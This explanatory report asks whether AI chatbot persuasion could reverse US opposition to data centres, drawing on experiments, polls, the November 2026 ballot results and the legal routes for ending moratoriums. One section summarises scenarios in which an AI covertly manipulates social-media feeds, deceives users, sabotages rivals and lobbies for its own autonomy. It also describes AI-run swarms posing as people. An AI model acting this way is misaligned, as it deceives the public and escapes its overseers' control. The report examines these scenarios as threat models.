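# Could AI persuasion at scale change political opinion and lift data-centre moratoriums?

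## What exactly is claimed, and what would have to be true?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people think or do. Data centres are the buildings full of computers that train and run those models. Local opposition to data centres grew quickly in the United States, and many local governments adopted a moratorium (a temporary legal halt on permits or construction) or a ban, which has no end date. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counted more than 500 jurisdictions with one or the other before the November 2026 midterm elections, when voters approved 40 of 41 further restrictions.

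Over roughly the same period, evidence grew that chatbots can change political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversation. Jack Clark (2026) called the results "definitive" in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 462*, though he noted that humans could match the AI systems once the researchers artificially constrained the systems. Could the companies that want to build data centres, or the AI systems themselves, persuade the public to drop its opposition?

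### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that AI can help a campaign win a close local vote. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on two large studies of chatbots and voters, expects something similar. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) quotes him calling the technology the coming frontier of innovation in campaigning. One of the two studies, the peer-reviewed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025), covered the 2024 presidential race and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. A ballot question on a single policy is fairly similar to a vote on a data centre.

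Campaigns have already begun to try this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes candidates who use chatbots to text with voters. One of them, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local consent. The weak claim therefore does not specify who benefits. A consultant who trains such chatbots told CBS News that they have a democratising power, but Myers and Rosenbluth report that researchers on one of the two studies warned of a "substantial persuasive advantage to powerful actors".

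The strong form holds that a very capable AI system could remove political resistance to AI's own expansion, even if that resistance starts out large and angry. People have argued for this mainly through scenarios and forum posts. One detailed example is the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, written in 2025 by Alex Kastner, who has a doctorate in mathematics and contributes to the forecasting group.

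In Kastner's story, the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. In August 2027 he secretly has an AI system train the company's next models to be loyal to him. Those models design their successors, and the loyalty passes down to a superintelligent system named Agent-5. In early 2028 Agent-5 and the company's oversight committee lobby Washington to combine all American computing power in a single project.

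By late 2028, Agent-5 runs the recommendation algorithms of most social media sites, or at least writes their code. It uses them to shape public opinion, quietly promoting favourable stories about the chief executive and demoting unfavourable ones. It also writes his speeches and tells him what to post. It gives everyone else slightly worse advice, and at key moments it sabotages his rivals. An ally of his wins the presidency, but the chief executive holds the real power.

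Kastner states four assumptions: developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what those goals are, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive wants power enough to seize it. If AI itself does not take over, the group's members put the chance that some chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%. That range covers every route to dictatorship, and Kastner presents his own as one plausible story among a few. His story doesn't mention town councils or ballot measures, but its mechanism carries over to data centres. A system that advises everyone and sorts what everyone reads could make opposition fade without arguing against it.

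Readers of the AI Futures Project post disputed that mechanism. One doubted that slightly slanted feeds and slight sabotage could raise the odds of a takeover more than about tenfold, which would still leave it unlikely because the odds start very low. The same reader thought TikTok could never have installed a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party, even if it had wanted to, because the losers tend to notice a large shift of power. The reader partly conceded the point after learning how far Agent-5 was meant to surpass human politicians. Kastner replied that the skill of the best human politicians might be enough if the system also knew what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence over them all. Another commenter pointed out that research supports nudging broad categories of people, whereas the story needs particular individuals to do particular things.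 That objection matters for moratoriums because a handful of council members may decide one.

In AI 2027, the same group's earlier and better-known scenario, an AI called Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics extremely well. The section on "superpersuasion" expressly avoids claiming that an AI could convince any human of anything. The public is hostile (a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem), but the project goes ahead because a small oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue. Voters' opposition fails because no decision-maker acts on it. The scenario describes a route that doesn't depend on changing millions of minds.

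Two forum posts give reasons to expect strong influence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI would persuade through trust rather than salesmanship. People will trust these systems because doing so usually helps them, so few would check a false claim mixed in with many useful true ones. *Risks from AI persuasion* is more doubtful about quick results, because humans should have evolved to resist strangers who try to talk them into important changes in short encounters, and existing persuasion techniques have a mixed record. But it also argues that persuasion is limited mainly by the personal time it takes. Friends and partners probably influence opinion more than advertisements do, and a chatbot can spend hours with each of millions of people without any superhuman talent.

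On data centres in particular, *the american people really hate data centers* takes the sceptical side. It says that arguments about costs and benefits gain "a few percent support", because people don't believe the promises and their stated reasons are often not their real ones. It attributes the opposition to an underlying dislike of AI, big technology companies, big money and new construction in general. The post quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who repeatedly found that people did not believe claims about water-saving cooling, tax revenue and jobs.

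These arguments differ on how far people would trust a chatbot. If people see it as another industry mouthpiece, they will be as sceptical of it as they are of a developer's brochure, but they may be more willing to listen to it than to any developer if they treat it as their own adviser. Neither forum reasoning nor polling establishes which view people will take.

### What a persuasion experiment measures

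Much of the hard evidence comes from experiments that share a simple design. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, British participants rated their agreement with political statements, talked for about nine minutes on average with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again.

Researchers measure persuasion by comparing the persuaded group with a control group, whose members have a neutral conversation or none. A before-and-after difference is not enough by itself, because people's answers drift when a question is repeated, and a participant may simply have thought harder about the subject. Suppose both groups start at 40 on a scale from 0 (total opposition) to 100 (total support), and the persuaded group ends at 50 and the control group at 42. The persuasive effect is the 8-point difference between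 their final scores. Random assignment makes this comparison fair because, on average, the groups then differ only in the conversation.

A shift in points on such a scale doesn't show how many votes changed. Someone who moves from 46 to 54 may have changed sides, while someone who moves further, from 20 to 30, will still vote against the data centre. An average shift of four points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, and these would affect the vote differently. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in Rand's American experiment, supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris and, on a separate measure, about one respondent in 25 switched their stated vote. Rand cautioned that a voting intention is not the same as an actual vote.

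How many votes have to change depends on the margin. If 51% of a town favours a moratorium, a campaign needs to win over about one in fifty of those supporters. But across the measures of November 2026, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and a campaign would have to convert more than a third of that majority to overturn it. The weak claim concerns closely divided towns, while the strong claim has to hold in places like Alhambra, California, where Truthout reports that 82% endorsed a ban.

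Durability is the share of an effect that researchers can still measure weeks or months later, which is rarely all of it. Persuasion changes what someone thinks, while mobilisation gets someone to act on a view they already hold, for instance by voting, signing a petition or attending a hearing. A campaign can gain from either, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore measured real petition-signing as well as attitudes, to see whether findings about opinion carry over to behaviour.

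### The chain from a conversation to a repealed law

If AI is to lift a moratorium by changing public opinion, the following all have to hold:

1. A conversation changes someone's attitude.
2. The change lasts until there is something to vote on or sign.
3. The person acts on it.
4. Enough people have such conversations.
5. Opponents do not cancel the gain, with AI of their own or without it.
6. Officials respond to the new state of opinion.
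7. The legal limit comes off, either where the town imposed it or through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one.

Some moratoriums could end in fewer steps. A binding ballot measure changes the law directly, so officials matter less, and a temporary moratorium can expire if nobody renews it. But the strong claim is about hundreds of places at once, which would take every step on the list unless a state or the federal government acted for all of them.

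An invented town shows how the steps combine. It has 10,000 voters: 6,000 want to keep a moratorium and 4,000 want to repeal it. Half of each side turns out, so the moratorium would survive by 3,000 votes to 2,000. A developer now offers conversations with a chatbot, and 300 of the moratorium's supporters accept. One in ten of them changes sides, half of those who switch still hold their new view on polling day, and half of those vote. The developer gains seven or eight votes. Each one narrows the gap by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it.

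| How persuasive the chatbot is | Moratorium supporters it talks to | Votes that change sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one mind in ten | 300 | 7 or 8 | Moratorium survives by about 985 |
| Changes every mind | 300 | 75 | Moratorium survives by 850 |
| Changes one mind in ten | 6,000 | 150 | Moratorium survives by 700 |
| Changes every mind | 6,000 | 1,500 | Repeal wins by 2,000 |

The second row matters most because it shows that even a chatbot that convinces every supporter it speaks to would leave its side losing badly if it reached only one in twenty. Neither persuasion nor reach can make up for a lack of the other. Campaigns do have trouble reaching people. One Democratic firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and got over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts.

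The same arithmetic makes the weak claim more plausible, though it is still harder to meet than its name suggests. Suppose the town favours the moratorium by 5,100 to 4,900, and half of each side votes. The developer then needs 51 voters to switch sides. With the modest chatbot, that takes conversations with about 2,040 people, or two-fifths of everyone who favours the moratorium. Mobilising its own supporters might be easier. The developer could win without changing anyone's mind by turning out 101 of the 2,450 supporters who would otherwise stay at home, about one in 24.

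The links can affect one another, so multiplying them gives only a first estimate, useful mainly for showing which link deserves attention. Someone who talks politics with the same assistant every week gets repeated exposure, which could increase both reach and durability. A persuaded voter may also persuade a neighbour. But news that a developer is using chatbots on residents could harden the opposition and lose votes that the conversations had won.

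### Who is doing the persuading

The chain also works differently depending on who wants the limit lifted and whether they admit it. Using AI to advocate openly is ordinary politics. After New York's governor imposed a moratorium on large data centres, Manhattan Institute's *How to Build a Pro-AI Majority* urged AI's advocates to win public support and granted that lobbying alone would not win it. A group that made this case through a clearly labelled chatbot would be acting openly. However, most states do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, so open and covert use are already hard to separate in practice.

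Covert manipulation by people hides the speaker or the purpose. It includes astroturfing, in which an organised campaign passes for spontaneous public feeling, and AI swarms, in which many coordinated AI-run accounts pose as separate people. Kastner's chief executive, who tilts news feeds, is another example. Participants in Rand's experiments knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, as Free Malaysia Today notes, so the experiments give little direct evidence about covert methods. Concealment might avoid the distrust that people feel towards a labelled chatbot, but it could cause a scandal if discovered.

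Even with full disclosure, it is hard to say when influence becomes manipulation. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose comparing how opinion shifts after talking to chatbots with how it shifts in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss a policy at length with balanced information. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six AI models. By this standard, even a large effect can be legitimate if it resembles the result of careful public discussion.

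Separately, an AI system could act on its own aims. In AI 2027, Agent-5 lobbies to get more autonomy and resources for itself and its predecessor, while its human users believe that it works for them. This case could be very hard to tell apart from the previous one. The AI Futures Project post concedes that a chief executive who takes power with a loyal AI would look basically identical from the outside to an AI that uses a chief executive before turning on him.

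## How strong is the opposition to data centres, and who can lift a moratorium?

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 7% were strongly in favour. Gallup modelled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that figure has never exceeded 63%.

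Opposition to data centres grew quickly. In June 2026 Semafor cited a pollster who had found 71% of respondents opposed to a data centre near their homes, up from 42% nine months earlier. The best evidence of a rise comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked about new local data centres in early spring and again in summer. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose 12 points in four months, the largest shift on any AI question in the center's surveys. Views of AI in general barely changed over the same months.

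This report cites two later polls second-hand. The Contrarian's *Undaunted* reports one by Fox News, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports one by the energy news site Heatmap.

| When | Pollster | Subject of the question | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg | New data centres in the respondent's area | 49% | 21% |
| March 2026 | Gallup | AI data centres in the respondent's area | 71% | about 25% |
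| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | New data centres in the respondent's area | 61% | 14% |
| July 2026 | Fox News | Data centres in the respondent's area, to support AI | 70% | 30% |
| August 2026 | Heatmap | Data centres in the respondent's community | 75% | – |

Gallup's and Annenberg's results were 22 points apart, though the polls were taken in almost the same weeks. Part of the gap probably comes from the answer choices. Annenberg lets people answer that they neither support nor oppose a data centre, and a quarter did so in the summer, whereas Fox's two answers add up to 100%. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which surveyed more than 3,200 adults, 65% opposed building a new AI data centre near where they live and fewer than one in five favoured it.

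A persuasion campaign would naturally target that undecided quarter, but persuading them would not be enough to win a vote. In Annenberg's summer survey, 44% of adults were strongly opposed. If all of them voted and none changed their minds, a developer would need the support of about nine in ten of everyone else to get a majority.

Heavy users of AI oppose local data centres almost as much as people who never use it. In Annenberg's survey, 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed a local data centre, even though only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Using AI earlier in the year also did not predict a person's later view of data centres. Familiarity with AI therefore doesn't seem to soften this objection, though the survey didn't test whether a chatbot arguing the developer's case would.

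People can dislike a data centre without wanting a legal limit. According to The Contrarian, New Yorkers backed a one-year moratorium by 46% to 21% in June, which leaves about a third with no firm view. Two Ohio polls taken shortly before the election gave different results. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites an Ohio Northern University poll in which 57% supported legal restrictions and caps on power use.

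### What residents fear and what developers offer

In April Gallup asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centres consume, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about the quality of life nearby, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share worried about money, including higher utility bills.

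Electricity bills seem to have been the main concern in Ohio. Isabel Nissley, a reporter interviewed in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), said people in several towns were already struggling and feared what they would have to give up next if electricity prices kept rising. They also complained that officials had told them too little about the projects.

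Secrecy makes the other worries worse. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) points out that companies don't disclose much of the data on their water and power use, so researchers' estimates of the effects vary widely. A community group began its own air monitoring near a Memphis data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Truthout reports that Google has since said it will stop asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Brookings also rejects the theory that Chinese propaganda is behind the opposition, because the concerns about bills and water are genuine.

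Developers and their allies respond mainly by pointing to jobs and tax revenue. WVXU cites a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce that put investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. In Gallup's survey, 55% of supporters mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quotes two Republican legislators in North Carolina who argued that refusing data centres would only send the jobs to Virginia or Georgia, and perhaps leave Americans' personal data stored in China.

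The argument about China has not persuaded many people so far. In a Fox poll, nearly eight in ten voters preferred slower construction that dealt with environmental and local concerns, while two in ten wanted to build as fast as possible to stay ahead of China and other countries. In Annenberg's survey, the share of respondents who expected AI to hurt America's competition with China was 38 points higher than the share who expected it to help.

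Better arguments do little to persuade residents who distrust the developer. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters responded to this problem by approving an ordinance that requires developers to post a bond backing their promises of jobs and tax revenue before they can receive tax incentives.

### The limits in force

*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counts over 300 local bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026. Other totals from the same summer range from 76 to more than 530. The figure of 76, reported in Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026), comes from a National League of Cities tracker that is not presented as complete and includes some failed attempts. The figure of more than 530 is Heatmap's, cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*,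 and covers every local law that bans or restricts data centres. Ohio alone had 125 local moratoriums before the November vote, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Most of these limits are short. E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* describes them as mainly pauses while officials write standards. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have adopted one since February 2026, for periods ranging from several months to a year. During that time, they cannot accept or approve new applications for rezoning, special permits or site plans. Charlotte's council voted unanimously for a 150-day pause.

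Permanent bans are much rarer. The National League of Cities' tracker listed three when it was published: Marshall County in Indiana, St. Charles in Missouri and Monterey Park in California. Monterey Park's ban came from a ballot measure on 2 June 2026 that rewrote the land-use section of the city's plan. The measure passed by 86% to 14% and stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

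New York has the best-known state limit, which rests on an executive order, not a statute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. It directs the state's environment department to withhold discretionary permits for building or expanding large data centres for up to a year (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). The order applies to sites that can draw more than 50 megawatts of electricity at once.

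New York's legislature had passed its own bill on 4 June. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the bill would also pause state permits for a year, but for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) lists rules in the bill that would outlast the pause, including a separate electricity and water rate for data centres and a requirement that they use 90% renewable energy by 2040. The bill was still waiting for the governor on 2 September, according to Hughes's *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026). One assemblyman who voted for it told BTPM that such bills often wait until December.

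Hochul can lift the pause by herself because it is an executive order, whereas repealing a statute would take a vote in both houses and normally a governor's signature. The order also affects less than its fame suggests, because the very largest data centres had not been going to New York anyway, according to The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*. Still, DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that projects needing nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid.

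Maine nearly became the first state to halt data-centre permits. Its legislature approved a halt until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project in a town that had lost its mill.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to pause AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI. According to Brookings, the bill covers sites with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling or high-performance server racks, as well as facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. It has won little support in Congress. If it became law, the pause would have no fixed end date, and no town or state could lift it.

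### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local questions about data centres. Press reports put the number of successful restrictions at 27, 40 of 41, or 43 of 44. The figures differ mostly because people counted at different times and in different ways.

The 27 is an early figure from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Whitelocks, in *Voters back wave of measures to curb Big Tech data centers*, reports that 27 measures had passed after a day and a half of counting. The polling firm Redbud Consulting has a larger tally in its tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* says the tracker listed 45 measures on the morning after the election. Restrictions had won in 33 and led in six, one had lost, and five had no results yet. FOX 2 Detroit later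 reported the firm's total as 44 wins and one loss, which matches the earlier figures if restrictions won all 11 unfinished counts.

Redbud's 44 of 45 is the most complete count, though Redbud warns that nothing in its tracker is certified. Truthout's 40 of 41 and Common Dreams' 43 of 44 cover slightly fewer measures, and each also has one exception. The exception in Redbud's count was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects.

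The "restrictions" in these totals include more than bans. Redbud also counts caps on power use, referendums on rezoning, agreements with developers, and advisory questions with no legal force. If a town asks voters whether to allow data centres and they say no, that counts as a win for restriction. Common Dreams describes its 44 measures as proposals to ban or pause construction, but the list is broader than that.

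The number of data-centre ballot questions in Ohio depends on how they are counted. WVXU's list has 21, the usual press figure, if Wilmington's four rezoning referendums are counted separately and votes to recall officials are excluded. Counted by municipality, there are 18. Truthout divides the 18 into 11 with outright bans and seven with other restrictions, but according to WVXU, at least eight of those 11 bans apply only to data centres above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts.

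In Sunbury, a city of fewer than 9,000 people in central Ohio, 79% voted for such a 25-megawatt limit. Amazon had planned a $2 billion data centre there, with construction due to start in 2028 and property tax breaks that could have run for more than 30 years. Elsewhere in the state, support for the 11 bans and caps ranged from 61% in Oregon to 82% in Granville. The only close results were on two milder measures, neither of which prohibits anything. Grove City's requirement for a citywide vote on very large developments passed with 54.6%, and a new zoning review in Sprigg passed with 53%. If AI can help a campaign win a close local vote, it might have mattered on measures like these.

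Voters mostly opposed data centres, whether that meant voting yes or no. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cites a second tracker of 46 measures, in which all 33 proposals to limit data centres were on course to pass and 11 of 13 proposals to permit them were on course to fail.

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled three city commissioners, each by at least 70%, and voters in Urbana recalled their mayor by 73%. According to WVXU, the recalls on Ohio's ballots targeted officials who had supported data centres.

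### How a limit ends

The number of people a developer has to convince depends on the legal form of the limit and on who adopted it.

Before a moratorium expires, officials usually draft new standards. The council then adopts them, perhaps after extending the pause, and developers apply under the new rules. A developer has to persuade a majority of the council not to extend the pause or adopt standards so strict that they amount to a ban. The public influences the outcome only by pressuring those members. For New York's order, developers must persuade the governor instead.

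**Council repeal.** A council can usually repeal its own ordinance by a simple majority. In Mason, Michigan, residents gathered 700 signatures against a data-centre ordinance they considered too weak. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that the council repealed it by 4 votes to 2 instead of sending it to the ballot, and the mayor remarked that the council could re-enact it at the next meeting. Two or three changed votes can therefore end a local limit or restore it. After November's recalls, council members who vote to allow data centres have good reason to fear losing their seats.

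Where voters adopted the limit, the council often cannot undo it without another public vote. Many of Ohio's new limits are amendments to city charters, which serve as city constitutions and normally can be changed only by a public vote. One of the Kansas measures places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only a public vote can reverse it.

To repeal such a limit, a campaign must collect enough valid signatures, or get the council to put the question on the ballot, and then win a majority. Collecting the signatures is easy enough in a small city. Opponents in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, needed 212 valid signatures for their ban and got 229, the last of them within hours of the deadline. Winning a majority is much harder. In an advisory vote in Monroeville, Ohio, 87% of voters opposed an ordinance to allow data centres.

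**A court can lift a moratorium** if a developer persuades a judge that it breaks the law, for example because the town had no power to impose it or did not follow the proper procedure. Public opinion is formally irrelevant. Courts can also keep a question off the ballot. Residents of Independence, Missouri, wanted to vote on tax incentives for a data centre, but a judge ruled in March 2026 that the city's ordinance was not subject to a referendum.

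The threat of a lawsuit is sometimes enough to stop a moratorium. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed one after a state senator wrote that the county lacked the authority to impose it and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

A state legislature can preempt, or override, town and county moratoriums, and Congress could try to do the same to state and local moratoriums nationwide. The decision would then rest with at most a few hundred legislators, plus a governor or the president.

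The 2026 elections made preemption harder in several important states. Truthout reports that the incoming governors of Ohio, Georgia and Texas have all endorsed moratoriums. A governor who wants a moratorium is unlikely to sign a law that bars towns from having one, though a legislature with enough votes can override a veto. Conserve Ohio, the group that helped many towns draft their measures, is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment banning large data centres. If voters approved it, the legislature couldn't repeal the ban with an ordinary law.

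### Getting round a limit without changing minds

Developers can avoid having to win over a hostile town by building in another one. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to limits in one state by moving to a neighbouring state with weaker rules. The industry makes a similar threat. When Hochul signed her order, a spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said the investment and jobs would go elsewhere.

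Sometimes a project needs to move only a very short distance to avoid a moratorium. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, plans a data centre at Brownsville, Texas, on land that the city has removed from its limits. The city's moratorium therefore does not apply there, as Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) explains.

Another option is to pay. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits in return for supporting a data centre. Days before the election, President Trump called on AI companies to pay affected communities a "dividend", claiming that unpopular projects became extremely popular once the two sides struck a financial deal. Truthout notes that he gave no evidence that this had ever happened. Residents could accept a payment without changing their opinion of data centres, as long as they thought the money was worth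 it and trusted that it would arrive. A bond like Perry's could help build that trust. These examples don't prove that payments would work in a town where four in five voters want a ban, but payments address concerns about bills more directly than an argument could.

A developer can also generate its own electricity, which avoids the wait for a grid connection and could protect households from some of the cost of new power lines. Hochul has said that companies should either bring their own power or pay a premium to use the grid. But the generators can also provoke opposition. In Memphis, residents, who already face a high risk of cancer, worried about air pollution from xAI's gas turbines, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued the company.

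Smaller sites can fall below the thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, which Tom's Hardware attributes partly to local opposition and partly to delays at their largest sites. A 24-megawatt data centre would be legal under Sunbury's new limit and below the threshold of New York's order, but it would exceed Urbana's 7.5-megawatt cap and the limit in the bill that Hochul has not signed. Replacing a single one-gigawatt campus would also take at least 40 sites of 25 megawatts or less.

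### How much do moratoriums actually stop?

Local moratoriums have stopped surprisingly little so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared more than 300 local bans with its records of thousands of data centres and reported that they had delayed only three projects. It published the result on X, and Tom's Hardware covered the details. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with a moratorium, but SemiAnalysis thought only 2.3 gigawatts of it were likely to be delayed. It expected the whole country to add 38 gigawatts in 2027.

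Local limits account for only about 1.5 of the 2.3 gigawatts, and New York's statewide pause accounts for the other 0.8, so the popular version of the claim isn't quite right. The total also leaves out Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centres. That pause applies even to projects that haven't asked for a grid connection. The law firm Bracewell expects it to last until mid-December, when the state's grid operator should finish a review. An analyst quoted by Whitelocks says Texas has more than 26% of planned American capacity, so a longer pause there could matter more than all the local ones.

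SemiAnalysis's explanation for the small effect is persuasive. Moratoriums usually block new applications and leave existing permits alone. To delay a project, a moratorium has to cover the site, be in force when the developer needs a permit, and leave no way round it. It also has to outlast any other delay, such as a lawsuit or late equipment delivery. Few meet all these conditions. SemiAnalysis found that Michigan's 45 moratoriums affect almost no planned capacity, and Google is developing a campus there on land where zoning already allows data processing. A moratorium did delay a project in one Pennsylvania township, because officials adopted it before the developer, NorthPoint, had filed for a special exception. It pushed local approval into 2027, and NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

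There are reasons for some caution about the audit, which SemiAnalysis carried out partly with AI research agents. The firm also sells its *Datacenter Industry Model*, the product behind its forecasts, to large cloud companies, chip makers and investors. Those customers want accurate numbers, but nobody outside the firm appears to have repeated the audit. The result is also a forecast of delays, and it covers limits in force by September, before the November votes.

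Other estimates of the effect of opposition are much larger. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) cites a count by Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local resistance, of 75 projects worth $130 billion that opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The group's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found about half that value over two years. These figures can be consistent with SemiAnalysis's because they include projects that ran into trouble over permits or were withdrawn under public pressure, with or without a moratorium. In Upper Sandusky, Smartland Energy withdrew its request to rezone land for a $900 million data centre after residents filled the public meetings, well before anyone voted on a ban.

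Shortages of power and grid equipment also slow construction, and a change in public opinion would not fix them. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of these shortages.

The moratoriums may matter more for projects that developers have not yet started. Of the 38 gigawatts of capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027, 22 were already under construction, and most of the rest had financing and site work under way. After visiting Michigan and Ohio, Archie Hall of *The Economist* thought the greater risk was that the limits would deter new projects, though he guessed they would affect where companies build more than whether they do. Amazon's data centre in Sunbury had a start date in 2028, so a count of capacity due in 2027 would not have included it.

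## How far does one conversation with a chatbot move political opinion?

A short written conversation with a chatbot can move political opinion by anywhere from a few points to more than ten on a 100-point scale, depending on the subject. Most of that change disappears within a year. The main findings of the large experiments include no separate figure for data centres or any other local building project, so any estimate for data centres depends heavily on which tested subject they most resemble.

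### Candidates and a ballot measure

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a study David Rand helped to lead, began with the 2024 presidential race. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens, asked how likely each was to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly matched each person with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. The chatbot had instructions to be positive and respectful, keep to the facts and acknowledge the other person's views. After three rounds of messages, participants rated their preference again.

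The effect was small, though bigger than campaigns usually get from advertising. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the shift of almost four points among Trump supporters was roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate came to favour that candidate slightly more. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, puts the overall effect at 2 to 3 points.

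The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before that year's presidential election. The chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, which Rand called "shockingly large". According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland reported a different voting intention afterwards, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

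The largest shift came from Massachusetts, where 500 people talked to chatbots about the ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* gives the sample size, and Vargiu and Nai report a double-digit effect. The estimate is less precise than the one from the other American study, which had 2,306 participants, but the gap between the two results is wide.

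Familiarity probably explains much of that gap. By the autumn of 2024 most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, so a chatbot could tell them little new. Far fewer had studied the case for legalising psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade in these experiments, according to Scientific American.

A data-centre vote resembles the Massachusetts measure in form, but many residents already feel strongly about the issue, as voters do in a presidential race. The Massachusetts result is probably a better guide to how the undecided quarter in Annenberg's summer survey would respond, and the presidential result to how the 44% who were strongly opposed would.

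### Hundreds of British policy questions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers far more topics. Between December 2024 and May 2025, its researchers collected 76,977 responses on 707 British political issues. These came from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, though press reports often treat the number of responses as the number of people. Participants talked to 19 language models, from small ones that run on a laptop to the leading commercial models of the time.

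On average, a conversation moved participants' opinions 9.4 points more than the control group's, and 15.2 points more among those who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. These averages include weak models and unsuccessful tactics, so the researchers also estimated what someone trying to be as persuasive as possible could achieve. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, its training and its instructions. Participants in those conversations actually moved 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed moved 26.1.

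Some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the message moved people 6.1 points and a conversation moved people 2.9 points more, so reading had about two-thirds of the effect of talking. A campaign that can't get residents to chat might still get some of them to read a page, though these participants were paid to read it.

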